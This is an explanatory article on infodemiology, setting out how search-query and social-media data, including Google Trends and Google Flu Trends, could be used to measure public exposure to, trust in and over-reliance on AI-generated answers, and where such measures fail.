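# Using search and social-media data to monitor public exposure to and trust in AI answers

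## What infodemiology is, and what there is to measure about AI answers

Infodemiology, from "information" and "epidemiology", is the study of the distribution and determinants of information, online or in a population, with the aim of informing public health and public policy. Researchers count search queries, social-media posts, web pages and clicks much as epidemiologists count cases of a disease. When they do this continuously for surveillance, they call it infoveillance. Most infodemiology research has concerned health, but the methods are not specific to health.

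Infodemiology can now also study AI answers, the text that chatbots and the AI features of search engines produce in reply to people's queries. Some AI answers are wrong, and a health agency, an election office or a newsroom might want to know how many people see the wrong ones and whether they believe them. It might also want to know whether people are rejecting good answers. Whether it can learn this from search and social-media data depends on what the older methods count and on what "trust in AI" means when it is measured.

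### Origins of the field

Gunther Eysenbach, the founder of the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, introduced the term "infodemiology" in 2002, in an article subtitled "The epidemiology of (mis)information". The worry at the time was bad medical advice on websites. *Advancing Infodemiology in a Digital Intensive Era* (Mackey, 2022), an editorial that Eysenbach co-wrote, quotes the 2002 article as describing "the study of the determinants and distribution of health information and misinformation". The new discipline would look for areas where ordinary practice and belief lagged behind the best evidence. The editorial adds that the original definition deliberately avoided the word "misinformation" because experts could not agree on what counted as such. That is hard to reconcile with the quotation, but the difficulty was real, and it also applies to AI answers, because someone has to decide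 which ones are wrong before anyone can count them.

In 2006 Eysenbach extended the idea from what people publish to what they look for, in a study that compared flu-related searches in Canada with flu cases. Later authors most often cite the definition in Eysenbach's 2009 paper, *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, which set out a framework for the field. The framework separates supply-side indicators, which measure what people publish, from demand-side indicators, which measure what they search for and click on.

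During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization adopted the word "infodemiology" in a narrower sense, to mean the science of managing "infodemics", which are gluts of information, some of it false, during an outbreak. Researchers have mostly kept the wider sense. In *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, Cruvinel, Jorge and Lotto (2026) survey methods from search analytics to network and sentiment analysis, and list chatbot responses alongside websites and discussion forums as material whose quality and readability researchers can grade. Such grading measures supply, meaning what a chatbot tends to tell people, but doesn't show who has received those answers.

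### The metrics

Eysenbach borrowed terms from epidemiology to describe the supply of information. *Information prevalence* is the number of items in a pool (web pages, posts, status updates) that contain a given keyword or concept. If 400 of the 200,000 health posts in a hypothetical collection repeat a claim that came from a chatbot, the claim's prevalence is 400, or 0.2% of the pool. Eysenbach's own example plotted the number of Canadian web pages about each of several cancers against the number of people who get that cancer. Breast cancer had far more pages than other cancers with a similar burden of disease, including prostate cancer, a disparity that page counts alone would not have shown.

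*Information incidence* is the number of new items per unit of time. If the 400 posts become 540 a week later and none were deleted, the incidence is 140 a week, or 20 a day. Eysenbach's center in Toronto was developing a monitoring system, Infovigil, that tracked phrases such as "I have fever" on Twitter in this way.

An *occurrence ratio* is the count for one concept divided by the count for a control concept. It helps when the size of the pool is unknown, as it is for the web. Eysenbach found 21.6 million pages that mentioned prostate cancer and 214 million that mentioned cancer, a ratio of about 10%. These counts are unreliable. A table in the same article puts "cancer" at 227 million pages, which would make the ratio 9.5%, and Eysenbach warned that a search engine may return different totals for the same query on the same day. The ratios still allow rough comparisons. For example, pages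 on cervical cancer made up about 5% of cancer pages in the British web domain and 2% in the Canadian and Australian ones.

*Co-occurrence* counts the items in which two concepts appear together. Eysenbach had in mind the names of a disease and a drug, as a way to follow how fast news of a successful trial reaches the public. With invented numbers again, if 50 of 2,000 posts about a drug also name a chatbot, the two co-occur in 2.5% of the posts. If 160 of 2,000 do so half a year later, the share is 8%. Co-occurrence is tempting for studying AI answers because it is easy to compute, but a post that names both a chatbot and a drug may be a joke, an advertisement or a complaint, and it need not contain anything the chatbot produced.

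All four metrics require a pool of content that researchers can search. Web pages stay in place where anyone can count them, but an AI answer is generated when one person asks a question, and usually only that person reads it. The AI answers that do reach a public pool are those somebody chose to post, perhaps because they were funny or alarming.

The basic demand-side indicators are the number of searches on a topic from a region and the number of clicks on pages about it. Eysenbach preferred to have both. Someone who searches for "cold" may or may not be ill, but if they then open a page on cold symptoms, we have a better idea of what they wanted. AI answers weaken the evidence from clicks. A 2026 paper on public health education, *AI Health Literacy*, contrasts the several results and websites of a traditional search with a language model's single coherent answer, whose accuracy users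 often cannot judge on the spot. Someone who reads only that answer leaves no click to indicate what they thought of it.

Researchers have limited access to data on AI answers, as they do with search data. Eysenbach noted in 2009 that only the search companies hold full search data. Similarly, only the companies that run chatbots hold full conversation data.

### Passive and active methods

In *passive* infoveillance, researchers analyze traces that people leave anyway, without contacting them. Infoveillance is *active* when a trace triggers contact with the person who left it. In Eysenbach's two examples of the active kind, a search for a flu keyword can bring up an advertisement linking to a short online survey, and a post about symptoms can draw an automatic reply from an "infovigil robot" that directs the writer to a questionnaire or some form of help.

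In a 2009 article, Eysenbach argued strongly for online traces as a complement to traditional surveys. National health surveys ask people to recall how they looked for information. Eysenbach described online traces as "direct and honest" and "free from recall or social desirability biases", meaning errors of memory and the wish to give a respectable answer. The traces also arrive in real time and cost little.

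The claim is largely right for search logs, because they don't depend on anyone's memory and few people type a query to impress others. It fits social-media posts badly, because people write them for an audience. Someone who posts that they would never take medical advice from a chatbot may already have done so. Active methods also lose part of the advantage, since people who reach a survey through an advertisement can still misremember or present themselves favourably. Even an accurate search log can show that someone asked about a drug interaction, but not whether they believed the reply.

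### Exposure, trust, reliance and accuracy

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, and it says yes. *Exposure* means he was shown the answer. *Trust* means he thinks the answer can be believed. *Reliance* means he acts on it by taking both medicines, whatever he would say about chatbots. *Accuracy* depends on whether the medicines are safe together, which he may never learn. Researchers monitoring AI answers could try to measure any of these, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

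People can be exposed to AI answers without asking a chatbot a question. Bandeira, Gonçalves and colleagues point out in *Viewpoint on the Intersection Among Health Information, Misinformation, and Generative AI Technologies* that companies are building generative models into web portals, apps and devices, so people meet the models' output while doing something else. Some will not remember it as AI. Exposure also does not imply belief. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* treats exposure, belief, intent to share, changed behavior and clinical harm as separate levels of evidence, and warns against inferring harm from exposure. Someone who sees an AI answer may doubt it, look elsewhere or ask a doctor before it leads to harm.

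Trust and reliance diverge more often than everyday speech suggests. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons for relying on a system that apply whether or not people think highly of it, such as saving time or reducing their workload. A survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American body, crudely illustrates the difference. In a sample drawn from a probability panel, 75% of respondents reported using AI and 13% felt very comfortable with it. Using AI doesn't necessarily mean acting on its answers, and the 13% excludes people who are only somewhat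 comfortable, but a monitor that inferred trust from use would have been badly wrong here.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Trust is misplaced when a person accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Human-factors researchers drew a similar distinction long before chatbots: Parasuraman and Riley, in 1997, wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. As probabilities, the two errors are:

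- over-trust = P(accept | answer wrong), the share of wrong answers that people accept;
- under-trust = P(reject | answer right), the share of right answers that people reject.

"Accept" can mean believing the answer or acting on it, and a study has to specify which. When it means acting, researchers call the errors over-reliance and under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured these errors through people's behavior, and found that the field had not agreed on a common metric. They also concluded that measuring trust does not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

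A small example shows why. In each of two invented towns, people receive 1,000 AI answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong.

| | Town A: accepted | Town A: rejected | Town B: accepted | Town B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (800) | 680 | 120 | 560 | 240 |
| Wrong answers (200) | 20 | 180 | 140 | 60 |
| All answers (1,000) | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

People in both towns accept 70% of the AI's answers. In Town A, they accept 20 of the 200 wrong answers (10% over-trust) and reject 120 of the 800 right ones (15% under-trust). In Town B, over-trust is 70% and under-trust is 30%. Its residents accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, so they cannot tell them apart. A monitor that recorded only the overall acceptance rate, in the bottom row, would show no difference between the towns.

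The problem is general. Write *q* for the share of answers that are right, *u* for under-trust and *o* for over-trust. Then

overall acceptance = *q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)*o*.

Even if *q* is known, this is one equation with two unknowns. With *q* at 0.8 and acceptance at 0.7, it reduces to *o* = 4*u* − 0.5. Over-trust is then 0% if under-trust is 12.5%, and 100% if under-trust is 37.5%, so an acceptance rate of 70% is compatible with any level of over-trust.

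Tracking the overall acceptance rate over time does not help much, because the models' accuracy changes too. Suppose an update raises the share of right answers from 80% to 90%, and people in both towns judge answers the same way as before. Acceptance in Town A rises from 70% to 77.5%, which looks like growing trust. In Town B it stays at 70%, although people there now accept half as many wrong answers, down from 140 to 70 per thousand answers.

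The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is probably the best guide to harm, but it is easy to confuse with over-trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a version of it called "overreliance risk", calculated by multiplying the rate at which models gave wrong answers in confident wording by the rate at which people relied on confident wording (about 65% on average). The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the comparison, and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. This difference may reflect the models more than the people. The calculation also assumes that people rely on confident wrong answers as readily as on confident answers in general, an assumption that a measure of over-trust should test.

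Denominators cause similar trouble. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The second figure is reassuring about people who already know the answer, but it leaves out those who start with a wrong answer or none, as most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom do. Even teams that had been right at first were misled more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

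An experimenter can fill in both rows of the table because they know which answers are false. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 participants true and false health information in one of three formats. Participants could generally tell true from false, but they found false information more credible when it appeared as an AI response or a forum post. Simply asking participants whether they trust AI would not have shown that the effect fell on the false items.

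There is also some evidence that people can drift toward the condition of Town B. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback on what was true were as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right all four times. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get such feedback promptly.

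The table has limits. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or can concern a matter of taste or ethics with no agreed right answer. A six-sentence reply may contain five correct sentences and one wrong drug dose. Researchers can split such a reply into single claims and judge each one, which works well enough for facts such as doses or polling dates. This method does not work for advice on whether to leave a marriage, and over-trust in the sense used here is not clearly defined for such advice.

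### The missing case count

Eysenbach compared searches with flu figures from sentinel physicians, doctors who report the cases of flu-like illness they see. Because these figures were independent of the searches, they provided a ground truth for checking the search data. A researcher could measure how far the searches ran ahead of or behind reported cases, and notice if they became unreliable. Cruvinel and colleagues stress that search data reflect public interest rather than the occurrence of disease, and advise researchers to read them alongside epidemiological figures, records of health-care use or surveys.

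No such series exists for misplaced trust in AI answers. The closest is a yearly count by Ibrahim and colleagues, who used three language models to identify cases of overreliance among 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database. That count covers all kinds of AI systems, includes only reported incidents, and omits right answers that people reject, so it cannot give the rate of either error. To place a single event in the table, a researcher needs the text of the answer, a judgment on whether it was right, and some record of whether the person accepted it. A search index contains none of these. A post may include a screenshot of the answer and a remark about it, but only because the writer chose to publish them. The company that runs the chatbot has the text but seldom has any record of what the person did afterward. Most of the relevant events happen in private, and the existing outside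 checks are surveys and experiments, which reach limited numbers of people at intervals.

Some researchers have nonetheless proposed monitoring confidence in AI continuously, on the model of vaccine confidence. Wass, Wu and colleagues state this most clearly in *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, a 2026 study of posts on X. They credit the idea to "scholars" and cite *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (2020), but there Gao, He and colleagues only call for future research to track public opinion on medical AI, and don't mention vaccine confidence as a model. The analogy seems to be Wass and colleagues' own. The Vaccine Confidence Project has also mapped attitudes to health AI, and its *Mapping global public perspectives on Health AI* (2025) appears on its website beside its maps of attitudes to vaccines.

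Trust in AI is harder to measure than confidence in vaccines. Vaccination leaves a record, so researchers can compare the confidence people express with the number of doses they received. The Vaccine Confidence Project also had 290 surveys to draw on when it mapped confidence from 2015 to 2019. Wass and colleagues acknowledge that experts have no agreed definition of trust in AI, and that measures taken from posts still need checking against surveys or experiments.

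The other difference, which would remain even with perfect measurement, is that higher confidence in AI answers is good news only when the answers are right. Health authorities can treat higher confidence in a vaccine they recommend as good news, so a single index serves them well. An index of confidence in health AI would correspond at best to the bottom row of the table, where Town A and Town B have the same score.

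## Search queries as a measure of public concern

For twenty years researchers have compared search queries with independent counts of illness. Some queries tracked the counts closely, while others stopped matching them after a few seasons. Google Trends, the free tool behind much of this work, can chart searches for "ChatGPT" or "is ChatGPT accurate" as easily as searches for "flu symptoms". Without a case count for comparison, it is harder to say what the ChatGPT charts measure.

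### How Google Trends builds its index

Google Trends publishes an index, not counts. Google takes a sample of the searches people make and strips out anything that identifies them. For a chosen query, place and period, it divides the searches for the query by all searches, then scales the results to run from 0 to 100. Researchers call the outcome relative search volume, or RSV:

RSV(*t*) = 100 × *s*(*t*) / max *s*

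Here *s*(*t*) is the query's share of all searches in week *t* (or day, or month), and max *s* is its highest share in the period. With invented numbers:

| Week | Searches for the query | All searches | Share | RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 million | 0.0020% | 40 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 100 million | 0.0050% | 100 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 120 million | 0.0045% | 90 |

More people searched for the query in week 3 than in week 2, but the index fell because total searches grew faster. If a news story in week 4 brings 20,000 searches out of 100 million, that share, 0.02%, becomes the new 100, and the first three weeks drop to 10, 25 and 22.5 although their shares have not changed. An RSV of 100 marks the week in the download when the query had its largest share of searches, but does not show whether the query was common or rare.

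Numbers from separate downloads are not comparable, so Cruvinel and colleagues advise entering all the queries in one session to put them on the same scale. But rare queries can then look like flat lines. If "ChatGPT" peaks at 100 and people type "is ChatGPT accurate" one five-hundredth as often, the second query never rises above 0.2.

Researchers can enter either a search term or a topic in Google Trends. A term retrieves queries that contain particular words. In an example from Google's *Compare Trends search terms*, "banana sandwich" in quotation marks also retrieves "delicious banana sandwich" but not "sandwich banana". A topic gathers the terms for one concept in any language, which makes topics suitable for comparing countries. The topic London, for example, includes the Spanish "Londres". Researchers studying doubt about AI need terms, because only the wording separates "is ChatGPT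 accurate" from "ChatGPT login", and they then have to translate every phrase into each language they study. Users can join up to 25 terms into a group and compare five groups at once, according to the Google News Initiative, Google's program for journalists.

Google Trends reports rare queries as zero, removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, and drops queries that contain apostrophes, such as "why can't I trust ChatGPT". It also excludes the searches that Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews run internally, which helps anyone studying the public because those searches come from software.

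Two downloads of the same query on different days can differ, partly because each uses a sample of searches. If the sample contains *n* searches for the query, the typical random error is about 1/√*n* of the total, or 1% for 10,000 searches and 20% for 25. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that an isolated spike in a rare query may be only noise. Cruvinel and colleagues recommend downloading the data several times and calculating the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when the downloads agree. Researchers can also average the downloads, which reduces the sampling error as long as each comes from a fresh sample. Neither step reveals how Google samples searches or assigns them to topics, which the company does not disclose.

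### Stitching a long daily series

Google Trends gives daily figures for periods under nine months, weekly figures for periods from nine months to five years, and monthly figures for longer periods. A researcher who wants daily figures around several events years apart therefore has to combine data from shorter periods. Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues did this in two passes for flu and COVID-19 searches in *Learning from pandemics* (2026).

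The first pass downloads the whole period at once, which puts all the months on a common scale. The second downloads each month separately, which gives daily detail, but with every month scaled to its own peak. To combine them, the researchers divided each day's reading by the sum of that month's daily readings and multiplied the result by the month's value from the first pass:

*D*(day) = *M*(month) × *r*(day) / Σ*r*

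Suppose the first pass gives July a value of 50 and August a value of 100. In the second pass, the busiest day of each month has a value of 100, and the daily values add up to 1,500 in July and 2,000 in August. July's busiest day is rescaled to 50 × 100/1,500, or 3.3, and August's to 100 × 100/2,000, or 5. The August peak is therefore 50% higher than the July peak, although both were 100 in their separate downloads. Mesquita and colleagues then averaged the daily values by week and rescaled the series to 0–100.

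The formula appears to have a small flaw. The daily weights add up to 1 in every month, so if a query's share of searches never changed, a day in February would come out about 11% higher than a day in January because the total is divided among 28 days instead of 31. Multiplying each value by the number of days in the month fixes this. Sampling error, which enters through both passes, is harder to fix, and many of the daily readings for a rare query will be zero. Mesquita and colleagues discarded terms whose series were mostly zeros with occasional high values, and many phrasings of doubt about AI would probably have to be discarded for the same reason.

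### The record with flu

Google did not share its search data with outsiders, so Eysenbach bought an advertisement for the 2006 flu study. According to the 2021 review *Social media*, Canadians who searched for "flu" or "flu symptoms" during the 2004–05 flu season saw a link that began "Do you have the flu?" and listed symptoms such as fever and cough. The link led to a patient-education site, and Google told Eysenbach, as the advertiser, how many people saw it and how many clicked. In the 2006 paper, the clicks in one week correlated at 0.91 with flu cases in the following week.

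The searches also came a week before visits to the sentinel physicians, which Eysenbach took to mean that people often look online before they go to a doctor. An earlier attempt to detect the SARS outbreak in the same way was not sensitive enough. The method worked for a common illness that many people search for in similar words.

Google then did the same thing with its full logs. In 2009, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the model behind Google Flu Trends, a public website that estimated flu activity in the United States. They started from weekly counts of the 50 million most common American queries between 2003 and 2008. They tested each query separately for how well it tracked the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in nine regions, as recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).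 The 45 best queries, added together, gave the best fit. The final model was a single line:

logit *I*(*t*) = α logit *Q*(*t*) + ε

*I* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that belong to the 45 queries, α is a constant fitted to the data, ε is the error, and logit *p* means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures used for fitting, and 0.97 with the figures for 42 later weeks that the team had held back. They were available one to two weeks before the CDC's reports.

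Testing 50 million queries against 1,152 data points was bound to produce some chance matches. "High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. The cut-off at 45 queries excluded both, but a query about flu can still follow the winter more closely than the virus. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned that worry among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold remedy, could make the estimates too high.

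Even while Google Flu Trends worked, it estimated doctor visits for flu-like illness rather than flu infections. Google had trained the model on those visits, and many people with a flu-like illness have some other infection. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, published in 2011, compared the system with laboratory tests for the flu virus over five seasons and found a correlation of 0.72, against 0.85 for the CDC's count of doctor visits. Similarly, a search index fitted to a survey question about AI can at best reproduce the answers to that question.

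Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which arrived in spring and summer. Google revised the model, which then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the 2012–13 season its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate. News coverage and changes to Google's search suggestions are plausible causes of the overestimates. Google discontinued the system in 2015. People noticed the errors because the CDC kept counting doctor visits. An index of doubt about AI could drift just as far without anyone noticing if there were no independent measure to compare it with.

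Later work has tried to separate searches by people who are ill from those by people who are frightened or curious. Mesquita and colleagues grouped search terms by how they rose and fell during the 2009 and 2020 pandemics, when illness and alarm both peaked. Models that used a selected group of terms were more accurate and more stable than those that used every term.

Flu researchers try to discard searches prompted by worry rather than illness, but a researcher studying public concern wants to count them. The flu record is therefore less encouraging for studying concern about AI than it first appears. It supports using searches to estimate how many people are ill, because those estimates can be checked against independent figures. It offers little evidence on whether searches can measure how many people are worried, beyond showing that worry prompts enough searches to distort estimates of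 illness.

### Symptoms in England, and the drift over years

Doctor visits are an imperfect ground truth, because people who search for their symptoms may also be the people who see a doctor. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) used a better one, a household survey that asked about symptoms whether or not anyone had sought care. In the winter of 2023–24, the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for National Statistics recruited 111,752 people from randomly sampled households in England and asked them about their symptoms every month. The paper used their answers to estimate how many people developed each of five symptoms each day, then compared the growth rates with those of Google searches for the same symptoms.

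The agreement between searches and the survey varied widely by symptom. At the best-fitting time shift, the correlation was 0.81 for sore throat and 0.25 for shortness of breath. Searches for shortness of breath rose through most of the winter, while the survey showed a peak in late December. The symptoms were all plainly worded physical complaints, searched for on the same website by the same population, yet a researcher without the survey could not have known which search series to trust. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a query about AI is reliable because a similar query was.

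The searches also lagged the estimated start of illness by 3 to 12 days. This need not contradict Eysenbach's finding that searches led doctor visits by a week, because people may fall ill, search a few days later, and see a doctor later still. Asplin and colleagues doubt that this explains the longest lags. They may have overestimated how long symptoms last, which would have placed the start of the illnesses too early.

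Over longer periods, searches and behavior can move in opposite directions. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2025) compared American searches with visits to clinics and emergency departments from 2004 to 2019. Searches for "cough" rose by 208% while visits for cough fell by 41.5%. For sore throat, searches rose by 290% and visits fell by 40%. Heumann and Steinhubl suggest that many people found enough reassurance online to stay at home. Yearly totals cannot establish that, because over the same years people also grew used to looking up minor complaints they would once have ignored. Under either explanation, a tripling of searches for "cough" does not mean that coughs tripled, and a slow rise in searches that question AI may not mean that public concern has grown.

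### Search studies of AI

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, built an index of American interest in AI from monthly searches for 20 terms between 2014 and 2023. Because each term had its own scale, they standardized the series and then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the series that explains as much of their variation as possible. They used the first combination, which captured 58.8% of the variation, as their measure of public attention. The second captured 13.1% and separated the later surge in searches about generative AI and its regulation from earlier patterns. A single series for "interest in AI" therefore blends at least two kinds of interest.

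The study mainly tested whether AI patents help to predict public attention. The model's forecasts of the index for 2023 were modestly better than forecasts from the index's previous value alone, with an error of 0.295 compared with 0.320. A simpler model using past patent counts and the time of year did equally well. The study found no robust change in the relationship between patents and attention around the AI milestones of 2022.

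To check the index against opinion, Rafe and Das compared it with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, and found a correlation of 0.57. But Pew had asked the question at only three usable points in time. Three pairs of unrelated random numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 60% of the time. A correlation of 0.57 would need 13 survey waves to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and more if both series were simply rising, since any two rising series correlate. Rafe and Das fairly call the comparison descriptive. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted their model to 1,152 data points, and it still failed. Even a perfect match would have tied the index only to how many people had heard a lot about AI, and those people could trust it completely or not at all.

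*From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) examines whether chatbots are replacing searches in physics education. It reports that worldwide searches for "electric charge" fell by about 26% between 2023 and 2025, with drops of 56% in Argentina and 8% in Australia. It compares these declines with searches for "ChatGPT" in Google's Science category in five countries. The average relative search volume for ChatGPT was lower in the United States (23.7) and the United Kingdom (19.6) than in the countries where physics searches had fallen most. Students asking chatbots about electric charge would produce this pattern, but so would a general growth in other searches, which lowers the share of any physics term. Five countries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

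A less ambitious use of search data, choosing questions for testing chatbots, avoids these problems. *Accuracy of Large Language Model Responses Versus Internet Searches for Common Questions*, a 2025 study of advice on weight-loss drugs, used the 25 top keywords related to searches for "Ozempic", "Wegovy", "semaglutide" and "weight loss injection" to develop questions that patients might ask. This makes the test less dependent on what doctors imagine patients want to know. The method assumes that people ask chatbots and search engines the same questions, although they can tell a chatbot much more about themselves.

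The closest precedent for tracking doubt through searches comes from outside AI. *Interests of Google users in information pollution terminologies* (Cruvinel, 2025) tracked searches for "fake news", "misinformation", "disinformation" and "conspiracy theory" from 2004 to March 2025. Searches for "fake news" rose in every country studied, while searches for "conspiracy theory" rose in some and fell in others, including Brazil and India. Only 52 of the related queries were about health, and 44 of those concerned COVID-19.

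The search data don't establish that people encountered more false information or became better at spotting it. People may have searched to find out what a politician meant by "fake news". The study also found that only 25 of the 250 countries and territories in Google Trends had enough searches on all four topics. Those topics are much broader than the accuracy of one chatbot, for which search data would probably be even scarcer.

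### Why people search for "ChatGPT"

The most obvious AI query, "ChatGPT", is also one of the least informative about public concern. Someone who types it into Google usually wants to open ChatGPT, just as someone who types the name of a bank usually wants to log in. Information scientists call such queries navigational. A rise in searches for "ChatGPT" is therefore some evidence of growing use, but almost none of growing interest in whether the answers are right.

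The number of searches for an AI product's name is also poor evidence of use. A person who installs the app or saves a bookmark stops typing the name into Google, and so drops out of the search data at about the time they become a regular user. Searches could fall for a year while use doubled. Excluding words such as "login" and "app" removes some of the navigational searches, but researchers still cannot tell why someone searched for the name alone.

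Tracking searches for chatbot names also misses people who see AI answers elsewhere. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that Google displayed an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results, for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries. Someone who asks about a headache and reads the summary has seen an AI answer, but Google Trends records only a search about headaches.

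People don't search for "is ChatGPT accurate" to reach the website, but the query doesn't show why they are asking. It may come from a patient who doubts something alarming they have just read about a medicine, a person who likes the chatbot and wants reassurance, a student with an essay to write, or an office manager choosing software. A health agency would want to find the patient, but all of these searches look the same in the index. Even the patient's doubt may not last, because Google may well answer the question with an AI Overview. The study of AI Overviews found that questions were significantly more likely than other queries to trigger one.

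Search data can also miss doubts about AI answers. A patient who suspects a chatbot's advice will often search for the advice itself, such as the names of the two medicines, rather than the chatbot's reputation. Researchers cannot distinguish these checks from other searches about the medicines in Google Trends, because it does not link a person's query to what they read before it.

### Testing a set of doubt queries

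Suppose a health agency combines "is ChatGPT accurate", "can I trust ChatGPT", "ChatGPT wrong medical advice" and twenty similar phrases into one group, and follows its RSV month by month. The number of such searches depends on how many people use chatbots (*U*), what share of them doubt the answers (*d*), how likely a doubter is to type one of the phrases (*a*), and how likely anyone else is to type one out of curiosity or for homework (*b*):

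doubt searches = *U* × [*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*]

The agency wants to know *d* and observes only the total, rescaled. To see how far this can mislead, let 2% of doubters and 0.5% of other users make one such search a year, and let the number of users double while doubt declines:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Share who doubt the answers | 30% | 20% |
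| Searches by doubters | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Searches by everyone else | 35,000 | 80,000 |
| All doubt searches | 95,000 | 160,000 |

If the total number of Google searches stays the same, the group's RSV rises from 59 to 100. The agency would report a surge in public doubt even though the share of doubters fell by a third that year.

Dividing by the number of users fixes the problem in this example, where doubt searches fall from 9.5 to 8 per thousand users. But the agency does not have the number of users, and if it substitutes searches for "ChatGPT", the navigational problem returns. If people move to the app so fast that searches for the name stay level while use doubles, the ratio rises by 68%, the same false alarm as before. A count of users from the companies or from surveys would be a better denominator, though the agency would still have to assume that *a* and *b* had not changed.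 A widely shared news story about a chatbot's mistake could change both within a day.

Over-trust is even harder to measure with search data than doubt is. Someone who accepts a wrong answer without hesitation has no reason to look up whether the chatbot is accurate, so the people most at risk don't appear in counts of such searches. Under-trust is almost as hard to measure, because a person who wrongly rejects good advice and a person who rightly rejects bad advice may type the same words. A low count of searches expressing doubt could come from a population that judges AI answers well, believes all of them, or does not use chatbots.

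The group of queries could still support narrower findings. If searches for "ChatGPT wrong medical advice" rose fivefold in the week after a reported poisoning, while a control query stayed level and repeated downloads showed the same rise, the agency could reasonably conclude that the report had drawn public attention to the subject. It could track how many days the attention lasted and publish guidance while people were looking for it. It would have to interpret growth rates carefully because, according to the Google News Initiative, Google labels a query "breakout" when searches grow by more than 5,000%, usually from a very low base. A query that went from 200 searches to 11,000 would get the label but still involve very few people.

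*Eclipse-Related Emergency Ophthalmology Presentations Following the August 2026 Solar Eclipse* is a good model for this restrained use. The study tracked British searches for six phrases, including "eyes hurt" and "looked at sun", over two days. It treated the results as evidence of when people were worried, and explicitly not as a count of eye injuries. The study also sought figures for Birmingham alone, but Google Trends offered no city-level data for its query. A local health department interested in AI should expect the same limitation.

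The wording of queries may be more useful than their volume. Cruvinel and colleagues suggest that frequent searches phrased as questions can point to subjects on which people want reliable information but cannot find it. If many people ask whether a chatbot can read a blood test, a health agency has a reason to publish an answer, however much they trust chatbots.

The agency could also run an advertisement like Eysenbach's, shown to people who search for "is ChatGPT accurate". It could link to a few questions about why they searched, what the chatbot had told them and what they did next. The people who click would not represent everyone who searched, let alone everyone who uses a chatbot, but their replies would give a rough idea of how many such searches come from doubt and how many from homework.

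## Social-media posts about AI

Researchers can usually learn more from a post than from a search, because the writer of a post states an opinion. Someone who posts "I asked ChatGPT about my blood pressure tablets and it got the dose wrong" names the product, describes the problem and expresses a doubt. Collecting and classifying such posts is called social listening. Public health researchers used it for years to track opinion about vaccines before anyone applied it to AI.

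### Vaccine posts and vaccinations

*Spatiotemporal trends in COVID-19 vaccine sentiments on a social media platform* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared posts about COVID-19 vaccines with vaccination coverage in 135 countries and territories. The researchers collected 13.1 million posts in 90 languages from X, formerly Twitter, written between November 2020 and March 2022. Two people labelled 8,125 English posts by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The eight categories included intent to accept vaccination, intent to refuse it, and distrust in government. The researchers then trained a multilingual language model on these labels and used it to classify all the posts.

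Before measuring opinion, the researchers removed 6.0 million posts, 46% of the total, that a model attributed to news outlets, advertisers, governments or automated accounts. They also averaged each user's posts, so that someone who wrote about vaccines fifty times counted as one person.

The share of users who expressed acceptance ranged from 33% to 78% across countries. After adjustment for other national characteristics, such as trust in science and school enrolment, each extra percentage point of expressed acceptance was associated with 0.79 points more vaccination coverage (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 1.34). Posts and behavior were only loosely related, and because the comparison was between countries, it can't show that the people who posted approvingly were the ones who got vaccinated.

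Posts were a poorer guide to changes over time. Worldwide, vaccine acceptance expressed in posts rose from 44% in December 2020 to 56% in March 2021, then fell to 33% by February 2022, while the number of vaccinated people kept growing. People may have less reason to post about wanting a vaccine once they have had it.

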